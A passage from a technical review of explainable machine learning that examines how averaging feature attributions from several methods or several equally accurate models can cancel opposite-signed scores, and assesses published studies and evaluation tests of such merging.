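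The rate of conflict also depends on which methods an analyst merges. On a linear model, the gradient and Integrated Gradients have opposite signs exactly when the feature's value is below the baseline. If the baseline is the average applicant and the data are roughly symmetric, that happens for about half of all scores, even though neither method is wrong. Methods that all measure the difference from one baseline would conflict far less. A rate of sign conflict published for one set of methods would therefore be a poor guide to the rate for another.

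Researchers who later experimented with merging had several attribution vectors for every prediction, so they could have reported rates for particular sets. Instead, they reported the quality of the merged explanations, usually measured with some version of a feature-removal test.

### The feature-removal test

The test checks an explanation against the model's behaviour. An analyst ranks the features by their attributions, replaces the top one with an uninformative value such as its baseline, and runs the model again. She then replaces the next feature as well, and continues down the list. If the explanation has found the features that support the prediction, the output falls early. With $x^{(k)}$ as the input after $k$ replacements out of $K$, the score is the average fall,

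$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[F(x) - F(x^{(k)})\bigr],$$

which is the area between the original output and the falling curve.

The usual form of this test treats positive and negative attributions differently. The next table shows the test's results for the original loan applicant, whose score is 0.65, when her values are replaced with those of the average applicant.

| Replacements | Ranked by signed score | Model score | Ranked by magnitude | Model score |
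|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income | 0.53 | Debt | 0.80 |
| 2 | Missed payments | 0.45 | Income | 0.68 |
| 3 | Years at address | 0.45 | Missed payments | 0.60 |
| 4 | Debt | 0.60 | Years at address | 0.60 |
| Average fall | | 0.14 | | −0.02 |

Both rankings use the same attributions, which are exact for this model. The ranking by magnitude does badly because it correctly puts debt first, and removing her debt raises her score. A test that counts only a falling output as success is therefore biased against merging rules that rank by magnitude, unless the features with negative effects have already been taken out.

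The replacement value also affects the test results. Rieger and Hansen point out that setting a pixel to black is itself informative on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which nearly every pixel is black or white. The model then responds to a changed digit rather than to missing information.

### ImageNet results with positive evidence only

Rieger and Hansen used an algorithm to divide each ImageNet photograph into about 300 segments of pixels with similar colour and position. They then replaced whole segments, rather than single pixels, in order of relevance. They compared LIME and five other methods with two merged explanations, both of which combined the five methods without LIME. Higher scores are better.

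| Network | Best single method | AGG-Mean | AGG-Var |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 78.7 (Grad-CAM) | 79.9 | 80.4 |
| ResNet101 | 77.8 (Grad-CAM) | 81.1 | 81.2 |
| ResNet50 | 80.9 (Guided Backpropagation) | 80.9 | 81.0 |
| VGG19 | 86.1 (Grad-CAM) | 86.6 | 86.7 |
| Xception | 75.0 (SmoothGrad) | 76.7 | 76.7 |

On ResNet101 the mean beats the best single method by 3.3 points, but on ResNet50 the two tie. The best method also changes from network to network, so an analyst who had to choose one in advance would usually have done worse than the "best" column. That variation is the strongest practical argument for merging in Rieger and Hansen's results. AGG-Var adds at most half a point, as expected, since its constant keeps it close to the mean. They chose that constant after also trying values ten times smaller and ten times larger.

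These figures can't show how much harm cancellation does, because Rieger and Hansen kept only positive evidence in the ImageNet tests. If their filter replaces negative scores with zero, it changes the mean of any feature whose scores conflict in sign. Feature A's scores of 0.4, 0.4 and −0.8 would become 0.4, 0.4 and 0, with a mean of 0.27, and A would rank second, behind C. With the signs kept, A's mean is 0 and it ties for last.

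They found that the filter made a negligible difference, but they made that comparison for single methods, so the finding may not hold for merged explanations. In the invented table, filtering changes only method 3's score for A, and method 3 still ranks C first and B second. If a removal test depends mainly on the top features, filtering would hardly change its result for any single method, even though it moves A from last place to second in the merged ranking.

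The paper mentions the filter only for ImageNet, so signed scores may have entered its tests on MNIST and FashionMNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. For these tests, Rieger and Hansen used a measure called Sensitivity-n. They removed random sets of between 10 and 780 pixels, a hundred sets of each size, and correlated the drop in the model's output with the sum of the removed pixels' attributions. On FashionMNIST both merged explanations did better than any single method, and on MNIST the mean and Guided Backpropagation did best. If the scores were signed, these results are mildly reassuring about the signed mean. But a few pixels with wrongly cancelled scores would have little influence on the correlation, because the random sets may contain hundreds of pixels.

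Rieger and Hansen also merged every pair of methods on ResNet101 and report that the merged version always outperformed the average performance of its two members. This resembles the squared-error theorem's result, but beating the average is a lower standard than beating the better member.

Their other main experiment tested robustness. They altered a hundred images so that the network's explanation of each would resemble that of a different image, while the photograph looked almost the same. The attacker knew which methods were in the mixture. The attack raised the correlation with the target explanation by 0.74 to 0.82 for single methods and by 0.54 for the mean of LRP, the gradient and Guided Backpropagation. The overlap in the top 10% of pixels rose by 0.24 for the mean and by at least 0.40 for each method alone. Merging clearly made the attack harder, but a region whose scores always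 cancel also counts as stable, as it does under Popoola and Sheppard's stability score.

### Weights fitted to robustness and faithfulness

An equal average gives a poor explanation as much weight as a good one. Decker and colleagues instead fit a separate set of weights for every prediction. Their procedure can be written with the error of each method. For faithfulness, the error $e_l$ is the difference that infidelity squares, between the predicted and the measured change in output. For robustness, it is the difference between the method's attributions for the original input and for a slightly noisy copy. Since the weights sum to 1, the error of the merged vector is $\sum_l w_l e_l$, and its expected square is

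$$\sum_l\sum_m w_l w_m\,\mathbb{E}[e_l \cdot e_m].$$

When the errors of two methods point in opposite directions, their product is negative and they offset each other, so both methods can receive weight even if neither is good alone. A standard solver finds the non-negative weights that minimise this sum. Decker and colleagues estimated the expectation from 50 random perturbations and evaluated the result on 200 new ones.

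They tested the method on 500 ImageNet photographs, with seven explanation methods per experiment. Compared with the plain mean, the weights fitted for robustness reduced average sensitivity (the expected change in the explanation under small noise) by 14% to 29%, depending on the network. On four of the five networks, the plain mean was less robust than the best single method. The weights fitted for faithfulness reduced infidelity by 7% to 25% relative to the plain mean. The largest reduction was on DeiT, an image transformer, where infidelity fell from 0.449 to 0.335.

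Decker and colleagues also ran a removal test on ResNet18, a smaller image network. A more negative score means the model lost more confidence in the correct class. With the top 10% of pixels removed, the plain mean scored −2.21, Guided Backpropagation alone −3.09, the faithfulness weights −2.66 and the robustness weights −3.36. When they averaged over removals of 10% to 90%, the faithfulness weights scored −9.50, slightly worse than the plain mean's −9.57. Lower infidelity didn't guarantee a better removal score, even though both are meant to measure faithfulness.

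The gains require extra computing time. Fitting the faithfulness weights took 0.75 seconds per image on ResNet18, while fitting the robustness weights took 7.5 seconds on ResNet18 and 37 on DenseNet121. Using more than three methods added little benefit. In a smaller test with 100 images, infidelity fell from 2.69 with two methods to 2.46 with three, and then only to 2.43 with seven.

None of these comparisons involves cancellation. Before merging, Decker and colleagues took the absolute value of every attribution and divided it by the largest one in the vector. Their plain mean therefore averages magnitudes on a common scale, so the gains above are over a rule that already keeps magnitude. Taking absolute values can also worsen the infidelity score. If an analyst replaces the loan applicant's debt with the average, her score rises by 0.15. Her signed attribution of −0.15 matches this rise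 exactly, but its absolute value, +0.15, implies an equally large fall.

With signed scores, fitted weights could still cancel a feature, and optimizing only for robustness would favor such weights. For example, if one method always returned the negative of another's vector, weighting the two equally would produce a vector of zeros for every input. Because that vector never changes, it would be perfectly robust.

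The faithfulness objective discourages cancellation that contradicts the model's behaviour, but cancellation can still occur because each method has one weight for all its features. Suppose two features, P and Q, have true effects of 0.2 and 1. The first method scores them 0.2 and 2, and the second scores them −0.2 and 0. If each perturbation removes one feature and both are equally likely to be removed, the best weights are 0.52 for the first method and 0.48 for the second. The merged score for Q is then 1.04, close to its true effect, but the score for P is 0.008, almost zero. The first method scored P correctly, but correcting its larger error on Q requires giving the second method almost half the weight. Adding more methods could prevent this trade-off if one of them was accurate on both features.

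### Comparisons that may have kept signs

*NormEnsembleXAI* comes closer to directly comparing a signed mean with a rule that keeps magnitude. It merges twelve explanations of a ResNet-18 for photographs from 50 ImageNet classes. Two of its three normalisations centre the scores and so can reverse signs. The third, second-moment scaling, divides by a standard deviation and does not change the signs. The paper reports the following results under this scaling for the average and for a rule it calls "max_abs".

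| Measure | Better if | Average | max_abs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping | lower | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| Similarity to the explanation of another class | lower | 0.167 | 0.658 |
| Sensitivity to small input changes | lower | 0.314 | 0.201 |
| Sparseness | higher | 0.469 | 0.276 |
| Top pixel lies on the object | higher | 0.79 | 0.68 |

The two rules tie on pixel flipping, which is a removal test. Pixels with strong but conflicting scores may be rare or unimportant in these images, or the test may be unable to detect them because it averages the output over a long sequence of removals and counts only a fall in output as success. The tie is evidence that cancellation did little harm to overall faithfulness here, but it doesn't show whether any particular zero score was correct.

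The result for different classes fits the idea that signs carry useful information. Evidence for one class is often evidence against another, and an explanation without signs can look the same for both. However, the paper gives no formula for max_abs, so it isn't clear whether the rule discards the sign or keeps the sign of the score with the largest magnitude. If it keeps the sign, feature A would get −0.8, and a removal test that starts with the highest scores would remove it last.

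*NormEnsembleXAI* lists cancellation among the weaknesses of averaging but still recommends the average because its results are balanced across the five measures. It also finds that some single method beats the merged explanations in each category, but no one method does so in all of them. This result is less favourable to merging than Rieger and Hansen's, and it comes from a broader set of measures and more methods.

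*Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, which Xu, Anguita and colleagues presented at a conference on neural networks in April 2026, examines when merging helps. They rank patches of 14 by 14 pixels and merge the results of ten methods. They then mask the 20 highest-ranked patches with the dataset's average colour and measure how well the network still classifies the images. A lower score means the explanation found more important patches.

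On ImageNet with ResNet-18, the best single method scored 0.34 and simple averaging 0.37. The four voting rules, which merge rankings, scored from 0.35 to 0.39. On DermaMNIST, a set of skin images, averaging was clearly worst at 0.57, compared with 0.52 for the best single method and 0.51 to 0.55 for the voting rules. Merging every available explanation was therefore often no better than choosing one good method.

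Xu and colleagues then filtered the explanations before voting. The voting rules have theoretical guarantees if every ranking $\pi$ is a noisy copy of one true ranking $\pi^*$, with probability

$$P(\pi \mid \pi^*) \propto e^{-\gamma d(\pi, \pi^*)},$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two rankings and a larger $\gamma$ means less noise. The true ranking is unknown, so they used the merged ranking in its place and kept the smallest top group of explanations whose distances passed a statistical test for this distribution. After filtering, the four voting rules scored 0.30 to 0.32 on ImageNet and 0.48 or 0.49 on DermaMNIST, better than the best single method on both.

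The improvement on this measure is real, but its cause is less certain. A filter that keeps only the top explanations would help even if the noise model were irrelevant, because it removes bad ones. The published comparison has no control that removes the same number of explanations by a different criterion. Simple averaging was also tested only without a filter, which gave the filtered votes an advantage. On a related measure, based on whether the predicted class changes, the best single method kept its lead on ImageNet, scoring 0.34 against 0.37 or more for every filtered rule.

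It is unclear whether Xu and colleagues kept the signs. They describe pixel attributions as positive or negative and mention the average absolute value as one way to score a patch, but their account of the experiment refers only to "simple averaging". Opposite signs could cancel only if the values were signed, first within a patch and then between methods. A patch has 196 pixels with three colour channels each, or 588 scores. If these scores had random signs and equal magnitudes $v$, their average would typically be only $0.04v$ in magnitude, so most of the cancellation would happen before the methods were merged.

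### Rank rule and signed mean on tabular data

Vascotto and colleagues kept the attributions' signs. They compared their rank rule with the signed mean of the same DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and LRP vectors, scaled to unit length. Their eight datasets are all tables, including two on banking and credit. The $(v, v, -2v)$ problem could arise in these data in exactly the form that motivated their rule.

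The robustness test creates 100 slightly altered copies of each test point, discards those for which the network predicts a different class, and merges the explanations for each remaining copy. The robustness score is the average rank correlation between the original point's merged explanation and those of the copies. One way of altering the points adds random noise. The other, called on-manifold perturbation, keeps the altered points similar to real data by moving numerical values a small step towards a typical data point nearby and sometimes copying its categories.

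Nobody knows how robust an explanation should be at a given point, so Vascotto and colleagues compared the robustness scores with agreement between networks. They trained three networks of different sizes on each dataset and recorded whether all three predicted the same class at each point. They assumed that points on which the networks disagree lie in unstable regions, where explanations should also be less robust. They measured how well the scores separate the two groups with the AUC, which is the probability that a random point on which the networks agree has a higher robustness score than a random point on which they disagree. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value below 0.5 means that the scores tend to be higher where the networks disagree.

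The next table gives the AUC under on-manifold perturbations, averaged over the three networks. The counts of disagreement points are calculated from the percentages that Vascotto and colleagues publish.

| Dataset | Test points | Points on which the networks disagree | Rank rule | Signed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beans | 500 | 23 | 0.571 | 0.485 |
| Cancer | 50 | 4 | 0.735 | 0.740 |
| White wine | 200 | 14 | 0.476 | 0.593 |
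| Adult | 1,000 | 101 | 0.702 | 0.670 |
| Bank | 1,000 | 56 | 0.667 | 0.388 |
| HELOC | 500 | 125 | 0.664 | 0.667 |
| Ocean | 10,000 | about 1,550 | 0.519 | 0.513 |

The eighth dataset, on mushrooms, has no usable AUC because the three networks agreed on every point. Of the other seven, the rank rule is ahead on four and the signed mean on three, and three of these seven differences are less than 0.01. Over all seven datasets, the rank rule has an average AUC of 0.62 and the signed mean 0.58. Without the bank data both average 0.61, so the evidence for the rank rule comes largely from that one dataset. With random noise instead of on-manifold perturbations, the rank rule is ahead on all seven except white wine.

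Some of these values depend on very few points. If robustness were unrelated to the networks' agreement, chance would typically move the AUC away from 0.5 by about 0.15 on the cancer data, 0.08 on white wine and 0.04 on the bank data. The gap of 0.28 on the bank data is too large to dismiss as chance, but the signed mean's advantage on white wine could easily be chance.

Even the bank result doesn't show that the signed mean hid an important feature. The AUC depends on how stable the whole merged explanation is and how well the networks' predictions agree, and measuring these doesn't require removing a feature. A merged ranking that always wrongly puts a cancelled feature last could therefore have the same AUC as one that always correctly puts it first.

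The comparison also changes several things at once, because the rank rule replaces scores with ranks, ignores signs when it orders features, weights the methods unequally and adds a penalty. Averaging the magnitudes of the same scaled vectors would have isolated the effect of discarding signs. As it is, the gap on the bank data could have come from the weights or the penalty instead.

### The missing test

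A more direct experiment would test only the features on which the rules disagree, those with a large mean magnitude and a signed mean near zero. For each prediction, an analyst would remove each of these features and measure how much the output changed. None of the five studies of merging above reports this test.

The selected features need two comparison groups. The first is features with similar mean magnitudes whose scores all have the same sign. Removing these shows how much the output usually depends on features with scores of that size. The second is features that every method scored close to zero. If removing the cancelled features changes the output no more than removing the near-zero features does, the merged zeros are correct. If it changes the output as much as removing the same-sign features does, averaging has hidden real effects.

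The measure of change has to ignore direction. For a feature $j$ and several reference inputs $r$, it could be

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bigl|F(x) - F(x_{j \leftarrow r})\bigr|,$$

where $x_{j \leftarrow r}$ is the input with only feature $j$ replaced by its value in reference $r$, and $R$ is the number of references. The absolute value must come before the average. For the applicant with an income of 70,000, halfway between the two baselines, the two replacements change her score by −0.08 and +0.08. The average change is 0, but $\Delta_j$ is 0.08. Averaging the signed changes would repeat the cancellation that the test is supposed to detect.

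Removing features one at a time matters for the same reason. When the analyst removed the original applicant's debt and then her income, the score rose by 0.15 and then fell by 0.12, a total change of only 0.03. If the analyst removes two features with strong opposite effects together, they can seem to have little effect.

The loan model is simple enough to run the test by hand. For missed payments, the gradient is −0.08 and Integrated Gradients gives +0.08, so the signed mean is 0 and the mean magnitude is 0.08. Replacing the applicant's record of no missed payments with the average of one lowers her score from 0.65 to 0.57. The signed mean is therefore misleading here, while the mean magnitude happens to match the size of the change exactly. For years at address, the gradient is 0.01 and the Integrated Gradients attribution is 0, so the mean magnitude is 0.005, even though replacing her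 six years with the average applicant's six doesn't change her score.

The test would take little computation on real data. The version of Adult that Vascotto and colleagues used has 12 features and 1,000 test points, so removing each feature once from each point would take 12,000 runs of a small network. Their robustness test generated 100,000 altered copies of the same points, about eight times as many. A categorical feature such as employment type would have to be replaced as a whole, since changing only one of its several inputs could give a person two employment types or none.

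One objection to the test is that removing one feature at a time is itself an explanation method, called occlusion, so the result partly measures how well the merged scores agree with occlusion. Occlusion can also miss features that matter. If a model outputs $\max(x_1, x_2)$ and both inputs are 1, replacing either one with 0 leaves the output at 1, but replacing both lowers it to 0. A cancelled feature could therefore look unimportant in the test because another feature keeps the output unchanged. The analyst can check for this by also removing pairs of features, as long as she reports the single removals separately, since opposite effects within a pair can cancel.

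The result could also depend on which reference values replace the feature. If two explanations conflict because they use different baselines, replacing the feature with a value halfway between the baselines may leave the output unchanged, even though replacing it with either baseline would change the output a great deal. The reference values should therefore include the baselines of the methods being merged. Conflicts that remain when all the methods share a baseline are more interesting, because the analyst can then check which method's score, if any, matches the measured change.

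## Studies of several models that fit the same data

Opposite signs can also come from the models. A bank that retrains its loan network from different random starting weights may get a second network that is just as accurate but counts a feature in the other direction. Researchers study such conflicts in the Rashomon set, which takes its name from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one incident. For a class of models $\mathcal H$ and a tolerance $\epsilon$, Laberge and colleagues define it as

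$$\mathcal R(\epsilon) = \{h \in \mathcal H : \hat L(h) \le \epsilon\},$$

where $\hat L(h)$ is the model's average loss on the data. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), a study of scene understanding, notes that definitions vary with a study's purpose, and that some require a good fit to the training data and others good performance on unseen data. A higher tolerance admits more models and therefore more conflicts of sign. For most model classes nobody can compute the whole set, so researchers train many models and keep the good ones.

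Two models in the set may predict different classes for the same applicant, or the same class for different reasons. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls the second case decision-basis multiplicity and measures it by how much the two models' most relevant features overlap. This measure has no separate category for a feature that is important in both models but has attributions of opposite sign.

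### How often equally good models disagree about signs

Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, did count signs. They trained 100 networks on each of three tables (Dry Bean, Breast Cancer and Ionosphere, a set of radar measurements) and 20 on AG News, a collection of news texts. The networks for each dataset saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. They kept the networks whose accuracy was within 5% of the best one's, which left 99 for Dry Bean, 100 for Breast Cancer, 51 for Ionosphere and 20 for AG News. They then used five explanation methods to compare pairs of networks on inputs for which both predicted the same class.

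Feature disagreement is the share of the top $k$ features that two networks don't have in common. Sign disagreement also counts shared features whose signs differ. On Dry Bean, where $k$ is 4, two networks that share three top features, one of them with opposite signs, have a feature disagreement of 0.25 and a sign disagreement of 0.50. The difference between the two measures is therefore the share of top features that both networks have in common but with opposite signs.

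Sign disagreement was notably higher than feature disagreement in half of the cases, and the two measures differed on AG News and Dry Bean. In other cases they overlapped almost exactly, so networks that shared a top feature nearly always gave it the same sign. The paper shows these results as histograms and gives no average rates, so it is hard to say how much magnitude a signed mean would have lost.

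Müller and colleagues also measured the distance between attribution vectors both with and without the scores' signs. Scores of $v$ and $-v$ are $2v$ apart with their signs and 0 apart without them, so frequent sign conflicts between large scores should make the signed distances noticeably larger. The histograms of the two distances overlapped heavily except for two gradient-based methods on Ionosphere. This suggests that large conflicts were uncommon in most of these sets of networks, although averaging the distances over many inputs could obscure severe conflicts on a few.

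Some apparent conflicts between models may be sampling noise. Müller and colleagues repeated each sampling-based explanation ten times on the same network. On AG News, KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that samples sets of features, gave vectors that were still 0.95 apart on average with 300 samples, compared with 0.012 for LIME. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and Rosenblatt, 2026) separates variation due to the model from variation due to the explainer by changing a separate random seed for each. SHAP runs still differed substantially when the model, input and prediction stayed the same. Opposite signs from two models are evidence of a difference between them only if the gap between the attributions is larger than the variation between runs on each model.

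Gradients also conflict between models, even though they have no sampling noise. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, plotted the gradients of several networks for one applicant in the German Credit data, and the gradients for some features had opposite signs in different networks. For the same applicant, the top five features from two networks with different random seeds overlapped by only 27%. For two different applicants and a single network, the overlap was 20%, so changing the network altered the explanation almost as much as changing the applicant. The German data are small, with 800 records. On Adult, these overlaps were 83% and 46%.

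Black and colleagues prove that two models can make identical decisions and have almost arbitrarily different gradients. Their construction also allows complete cancellation. Let $s(x)$ be +1 for approval and −1 for refusal, let $g$ be a smooth bounded function, and let $C$ be larger than any value of $|g|$. The models

$$h_1(x) = C\,s(x) + g(x), \qquad h_2(x) = C\,s(x) - g(x)$$

both approve exactly the applicants for whom $s(x) = 1$. Away from the boundary between approval and refusal, their gradients are $\nabla g$ and $-\nabla g$, which average to zero for every feature. This is correct for the averaged model, whose output $C\,s(x)$ is flat on each side of the boundary. But the features still determine which side an applicant is on.

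More recent papers treat such conflicts as an established problem. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 result by Brunet and colleagues that models with nearly identical accuracy can give a feature opposite signs, and adds that no diagnostic predicts when this will happen. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that if two correlated features are interchangeable in the data, swapping their roles in a model swaps their attributions without changing the expected loss. For the bank's duplicated income columns, the network $-x_1 + 3x_2$ becomes $3x_1 - x_2$, and each column's attribution is −1 in one network and 3 in the other. The theorem is about rankings, though, and a swap creates a conflict of sign only if the two original attributions had opposite signs.

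### Why larger ensembles agree more

Black and colleagues proposed selective ensembles as a remedy for this instability. A selective ensemble takes a majority vote among its networks and abstains if the majority could easily be due to chance. With their 5% threshold, an ensemble of five always abstains, because even a unanimous vote has a probability of $2 \times (1/2)^5 = 6.25\%$ if each network votes at random. Ensembles of ten or more did not contradict each other on any test point in the seven datasets.

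Black and colleagues explained an ensemble's prediction by averaging its networks' gradients for the majority class. The explanations of different ensembles became more similar as the number of networks in each grew, and ensembling roughly doubled agreement on the study's main measures. This was an early result in favour of averaging over models, but agreement between the averages does not show that they preserved the features' importance.

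A simple model makes the difference clear. Suppose each network's attribution vector is the sum of a part common to all networks and an independent deviation. If the vectors of two single networks have a correlation of $r$, the averages of two separate ensembles of $n$ networks have a correlation of

$$r_n = \frac{nr}{1 + (n-1)r}.$$

The typical size of the averaged scores, as a fraction of a single network's, is

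$$\sqrt{r + \frac{1-r}{n}}.$$

With $r = 0.25$, close to the rank correlation that Black and colleagues report for German Credit, ensembles of 15 would have a correlation of 0.83, and their scores would be 45% smaller than a single network's. If a feature's direction depended entirely on the random seed, its score would shrink towards zero in every ensemble, which would also count as agreement. The lost magnitude might be harmless variation or a real effect in each network. A measure of agreement can't distinguish these, and Black and colleagues did not remove features to test which it was.

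### Merging three types of model

*Beyond single-model XAI*, a 2025 study by Vascotto and her co-authors, averages explanations from models that differ by more than a random seed. It combines the explanations of a nearest-neighbour classifier, a random forest and a neural network on five datasets. The study uses DeepLIFT to explain the network and its own new methods to explain the other two models.

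The forest's method follows the input down each decision tree. At every split it adds the node's impurity, a measure of how mixed the classes are there, to the feature used for the split. If $u_j$ is feature $j$'s total over the trees that vote for the predicted class, $w_j$ its total over the others and $p$ the forest's probability for the predicted class, the score before scaling is

$$e_j = (1 - p + 0.01)\,u_j - p\,w_j .$$

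This formula can cancel a feature before any merging. Suppose 20 of 25 trees vote for approval, so that $p = 0.8$, and all 25 use debt, each adding 0.4. Then $u_j = 8$, $w_j = 2$ and the score is $0.21 \times 8 - 0.8 \times 2 = 0.08$. A feature that only five of the approving trees use, with the same impurity per tree, gets $0.21 \times 2 = 0.42$. The method gives higher scores to features that distinguish the approving trees from the dissenting ones, so a feature that every tree uses can score near zero.

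Each of the three models has a different explanation method, so the linearity theorem does not apply, and the merged vector is not the attribution of an averaged model. The models also differ in accuracy. On the Adult training data, the nearest-neighbour classifier is 81% accurate and the network 91%. The bank data is the only dataset on which all three models would qualify under the 5% rule that Müller and colleagues used.

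The study reverses the signs of a dissenting model's scaled vector, then takes the signed mean of the three vectors. It measures robustness as the researchers had for single networks, by rank correlation with slightly altered copies. The last column of the table gives the plain average of the three single-model scores.

| Dataset | Nearest neighbours | Forest | Network | Merged | Average of the three |
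|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 61.1 | 88.7 | 85.0 | 74.6 | 78.3 |
| Bank | 52.3 | 73.5 | 78.7 | 65.8 | 68.2 |
| HELOC | 71.0 | 80.6 | 84.2 | 77.9 | 78.6 |
| Cancer | 83.3 | 81.1 | 98.4 | 84.9 | 87.6 |
| White wine | 69.6 | 66.6 | 93.0 | 66.7 | 76.4 |

The merged explanation is less robust than the best single model's on every dataset, and it is also less robust than the average of the three. On white wine it is barely better than the worst single model's. The comparison even favours merging, because the merged explanation is tested only on altered copies for which all three models keep their predictions. *Beyond single-model XAI* regards this robustness as acceptable and values the merged explanation as a conservative summary of several models.

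Near-cancellation could explain part of the shortfall. If a feature scores 0.50 in one model and −0.48 in another, its mean score is 0.01. If the second score moves to −0.52, the mean becomes −0.01, and the feature may change rank among others with small mean scores, even though neither model's score has changed much. The study does not test this explanation, and the instability of the nearest-neighbour scores is another likely cause.

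The study also checks whether explanations are less robust where the three models disagree about the class. On this test, the merged explanation never does better than the best single model. It ties with the forest on the cancer data, where the models disagree on only four test points, and does no better than chance on the white wine data.

In one example from the Adult dataset, models of different types gave large scores of opposite signs to six of one person's twelve features. The study describes the averaged score as desirable because it keeps the direction of the stronger signals and shrinks as the disagreement grows. Yet the first future improvement it lists is a rule that can handle $(v, v, -2v)$, where the scores average to zero.

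Both judgements are reasonable, but they imply different uses of the score. Zero is the right result for $(v, v, -2v)$ if the score should measure how far the models jointly support a direction, since the evidence on the two sides is equal. If the score should measure whether the feature matters to the models, zero is wrong, and so is the partial shrinkage that the study counts as an advantage. The merged score for $(v, v, -1.9v)$ is $0.03v$, which is no more informative about importance than an exact zero, so fixing only the exact case would leave nearly all of the problem unsolved.

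### Stating only what all good models agree on

Laberge and colleagues avoid this choice by not merging the attributions into a single score. They report a feature's attribution as positive or negative only if it has that sign in every model in the Rashomon set. Among the features that pass this test, they rank one as more important than another only if its magnitude is at least as large in every model. This produces a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs of features unranked.

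In their example with five networks, the target is

$$f(x) = -8\cos(x_1 - x_2)\cos(x_1 + x_2) + 1.5\,x_3$$

and $x_4$ has no effect. At the input they examine, all four features have the same value, and the true function treats $x_1$ and $x_2$ symmetrically. The five networks are all accurate, with typical errors between 0.47 and 0.62 on a target whose standard deviation is 4.91.

| Feature | Mean SHAP attribution | What the five networks agree on |
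|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 3.90 | positive, more important than $x_3$ |
| $x_2$ | 4.65 | positive, more important than $x_3$ |
| $x_3$ | 2.23 | positive |
| $x_4$ | −0.15 | nothing: the sign is contested |

Averaging the attributions ranks $x_2$ above $x_1$, which is inconsistent with the symmetry of the target. Four of the five networks give this order, but the fifth, which has the second-lowest error, reverses it. Laberge and colleagues therefore leave the pair unranked. They remove $x_4$ from the explanation because its attribution is positive in some networks and negative in others.

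A removed feature may still be important. In a study of house prices, Laberge and colleagues allowed models whose error was up to \$200 above the minimum. For the cheapest house, the absence of a garage clearly lowered the predicted price in the best-fitting model, but the sign of the effect varied across the set, so the feature was removed. For one of the most expensive houses, a large garage raised the predicted price in every model, and the feature stayed.

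The consequences are more serious when the feature is race. Laberge and colleagues fitted models to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial system for predicting reoffending, and compared a 22-year-old Black man with a 54-year-old white man who had a longer record but a lower risk score. In the best-fitting model, race contributed to the younger man's higher score. Some models whose loss was at most 2% higher gave race a negative attribution, so race dropped out of the explanation, while age remained the most important feature. Laberge and colleagues warn that these models use seven features and only imitate COMPAS, which uses 137 factors.

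A reader who sees only the partial order can't tell whether a missing feature is useless, like $x_4$, or strong in some of the models. A zero from averaging is ambiguous in the same way. Laberge and colleagues also publish bar charts of the range of each feature's attribution across the set of models, which distinguish a narrow range around zero from a wide one.

For linear and additive models, they compute this range exactly. If $\hat\phi_j$ is the attribution in the best-fitting model and $\hat L_{\min}$ is that model's loss, the range is

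$$\hat\phi_j \pm \kappa_j\sqrt{\epsilon - \hat L_{\min}},$$

where $\kappa_j$ depends on the data and the input. The sign is contested when the second term is larger than $|\hat\phi_j|$. In a linear model with two standardised features whose correlation is $\rho$, $\kappa_j$ is $|x_j|/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. Suppose $x_j = 1$, $\hat\phi_j = 1$ and the loss may exceed the minimum by 0.01. With uncorrelated features, the attribution ranges from 0.9 to 1.1. With a correlation of 0.999, it ranges from about −1.2 to 3.2, and its sign is contested although the best-fitting attribution is the same. A contested sign can therefore come from a weak effect or from a close substitute. In the house study, Laberge and colleagues kept only one feature from each highly correlated pair because they expected such pairs to make conflicts worse.

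For random forests, they use a different calculation. They train 1,000 trees and consider every forest that contains at least $m$ of them. The lowest attribution that any of these forests can give a feature is the mean of the $m$ lowest attributions among the trees, and the highest is the mean of the $m$ highest. If both means have the same sign, every one of these forests gives the feature an attribution with that sign.

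Laberge and colleagues prove that the partial order never contradicts the signed mean. When all the models agree on the signs of features $i$ and $j$, averaging cancels nothing, so the size of each signed mean equals the mean magnitude. If every model also gives $|\phi_i| \le |\phi_j|$, the averages have the same order. The method ranks only features with a net-to-gross ratio of 1.

The drawback of this caution is that one model in the set can rule out a statement that all the others support, and a higher tolerance can only rule out more statements. If the tolerance is too high, almost nothing remains to report. Laberge and colleagues plot the share of possible statements that remain at each tolerance and look for a point beyond which the share falls only slowly, so that a slightly higher tolerance would rule out few more. The choice of tolerance affects whether a bank tells a loan applicant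 about a feature, so the bank would have to publish its tolerance with the explanation.

### Averaging the models before explaining them

Paillard and colleagues, in work presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, recommend averaging the models' predictions and explaining the result. For Integrated Gradients the order makes no difference, because the method is linear in the model. It does matter for importance measures based on loss, which give each feature one score for a whole dataset. Leave-one-covariate-out importance (LOCO) is the increase in expected loss when a feature is unavailable:

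$$\psi(j) = R(f_\star^{-j}) - R(f_\star),$$

where $R$ is the expected loss, $f_\star$ is the best possible model and $f_\star^{-j}$ is the best one without feature $j$.

A trained model is worse than the best possible one, and the difference is its excess risk, $\mathcal E$. With $\mathcal E^{-j}$ as the excess risk of the model trained without feature $j$, Paillard and colleagues show that

$$\text{estimated importance} - \text{true importance} = \mathcal E^{-j} - \mathcal E + O_P(n^{-1/2}).$$

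The last term is sampling error, which shrinks as the amount of data $n$ grows. Suppose the lowest possible loss is 1.0 with income and 1.5 without it, so income's true importance is 0.5. If the trained models have losses of 1.3 with income and 1.6 without it, the estimate is 0.3. Its error of −0.2 equals $0.1 - 0.3$, the excess risk without income minus the excess risk with it. Averaging the estimates from ten such pairs of models would still give 0.3.

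Averaging predictions can reduce the excess risks themselves. With squared loss, an averaged model's expected loss is lower than its members' average loss by the spread of their predictions, just as the squared error of a mean attribution is lower by the spread between methods. Paillard and colleagues derive that for $B$ models whose outputs have a pairwise correlation of $\rho$, explaining the averaged model multiplies the error in importance by

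$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{B},$$

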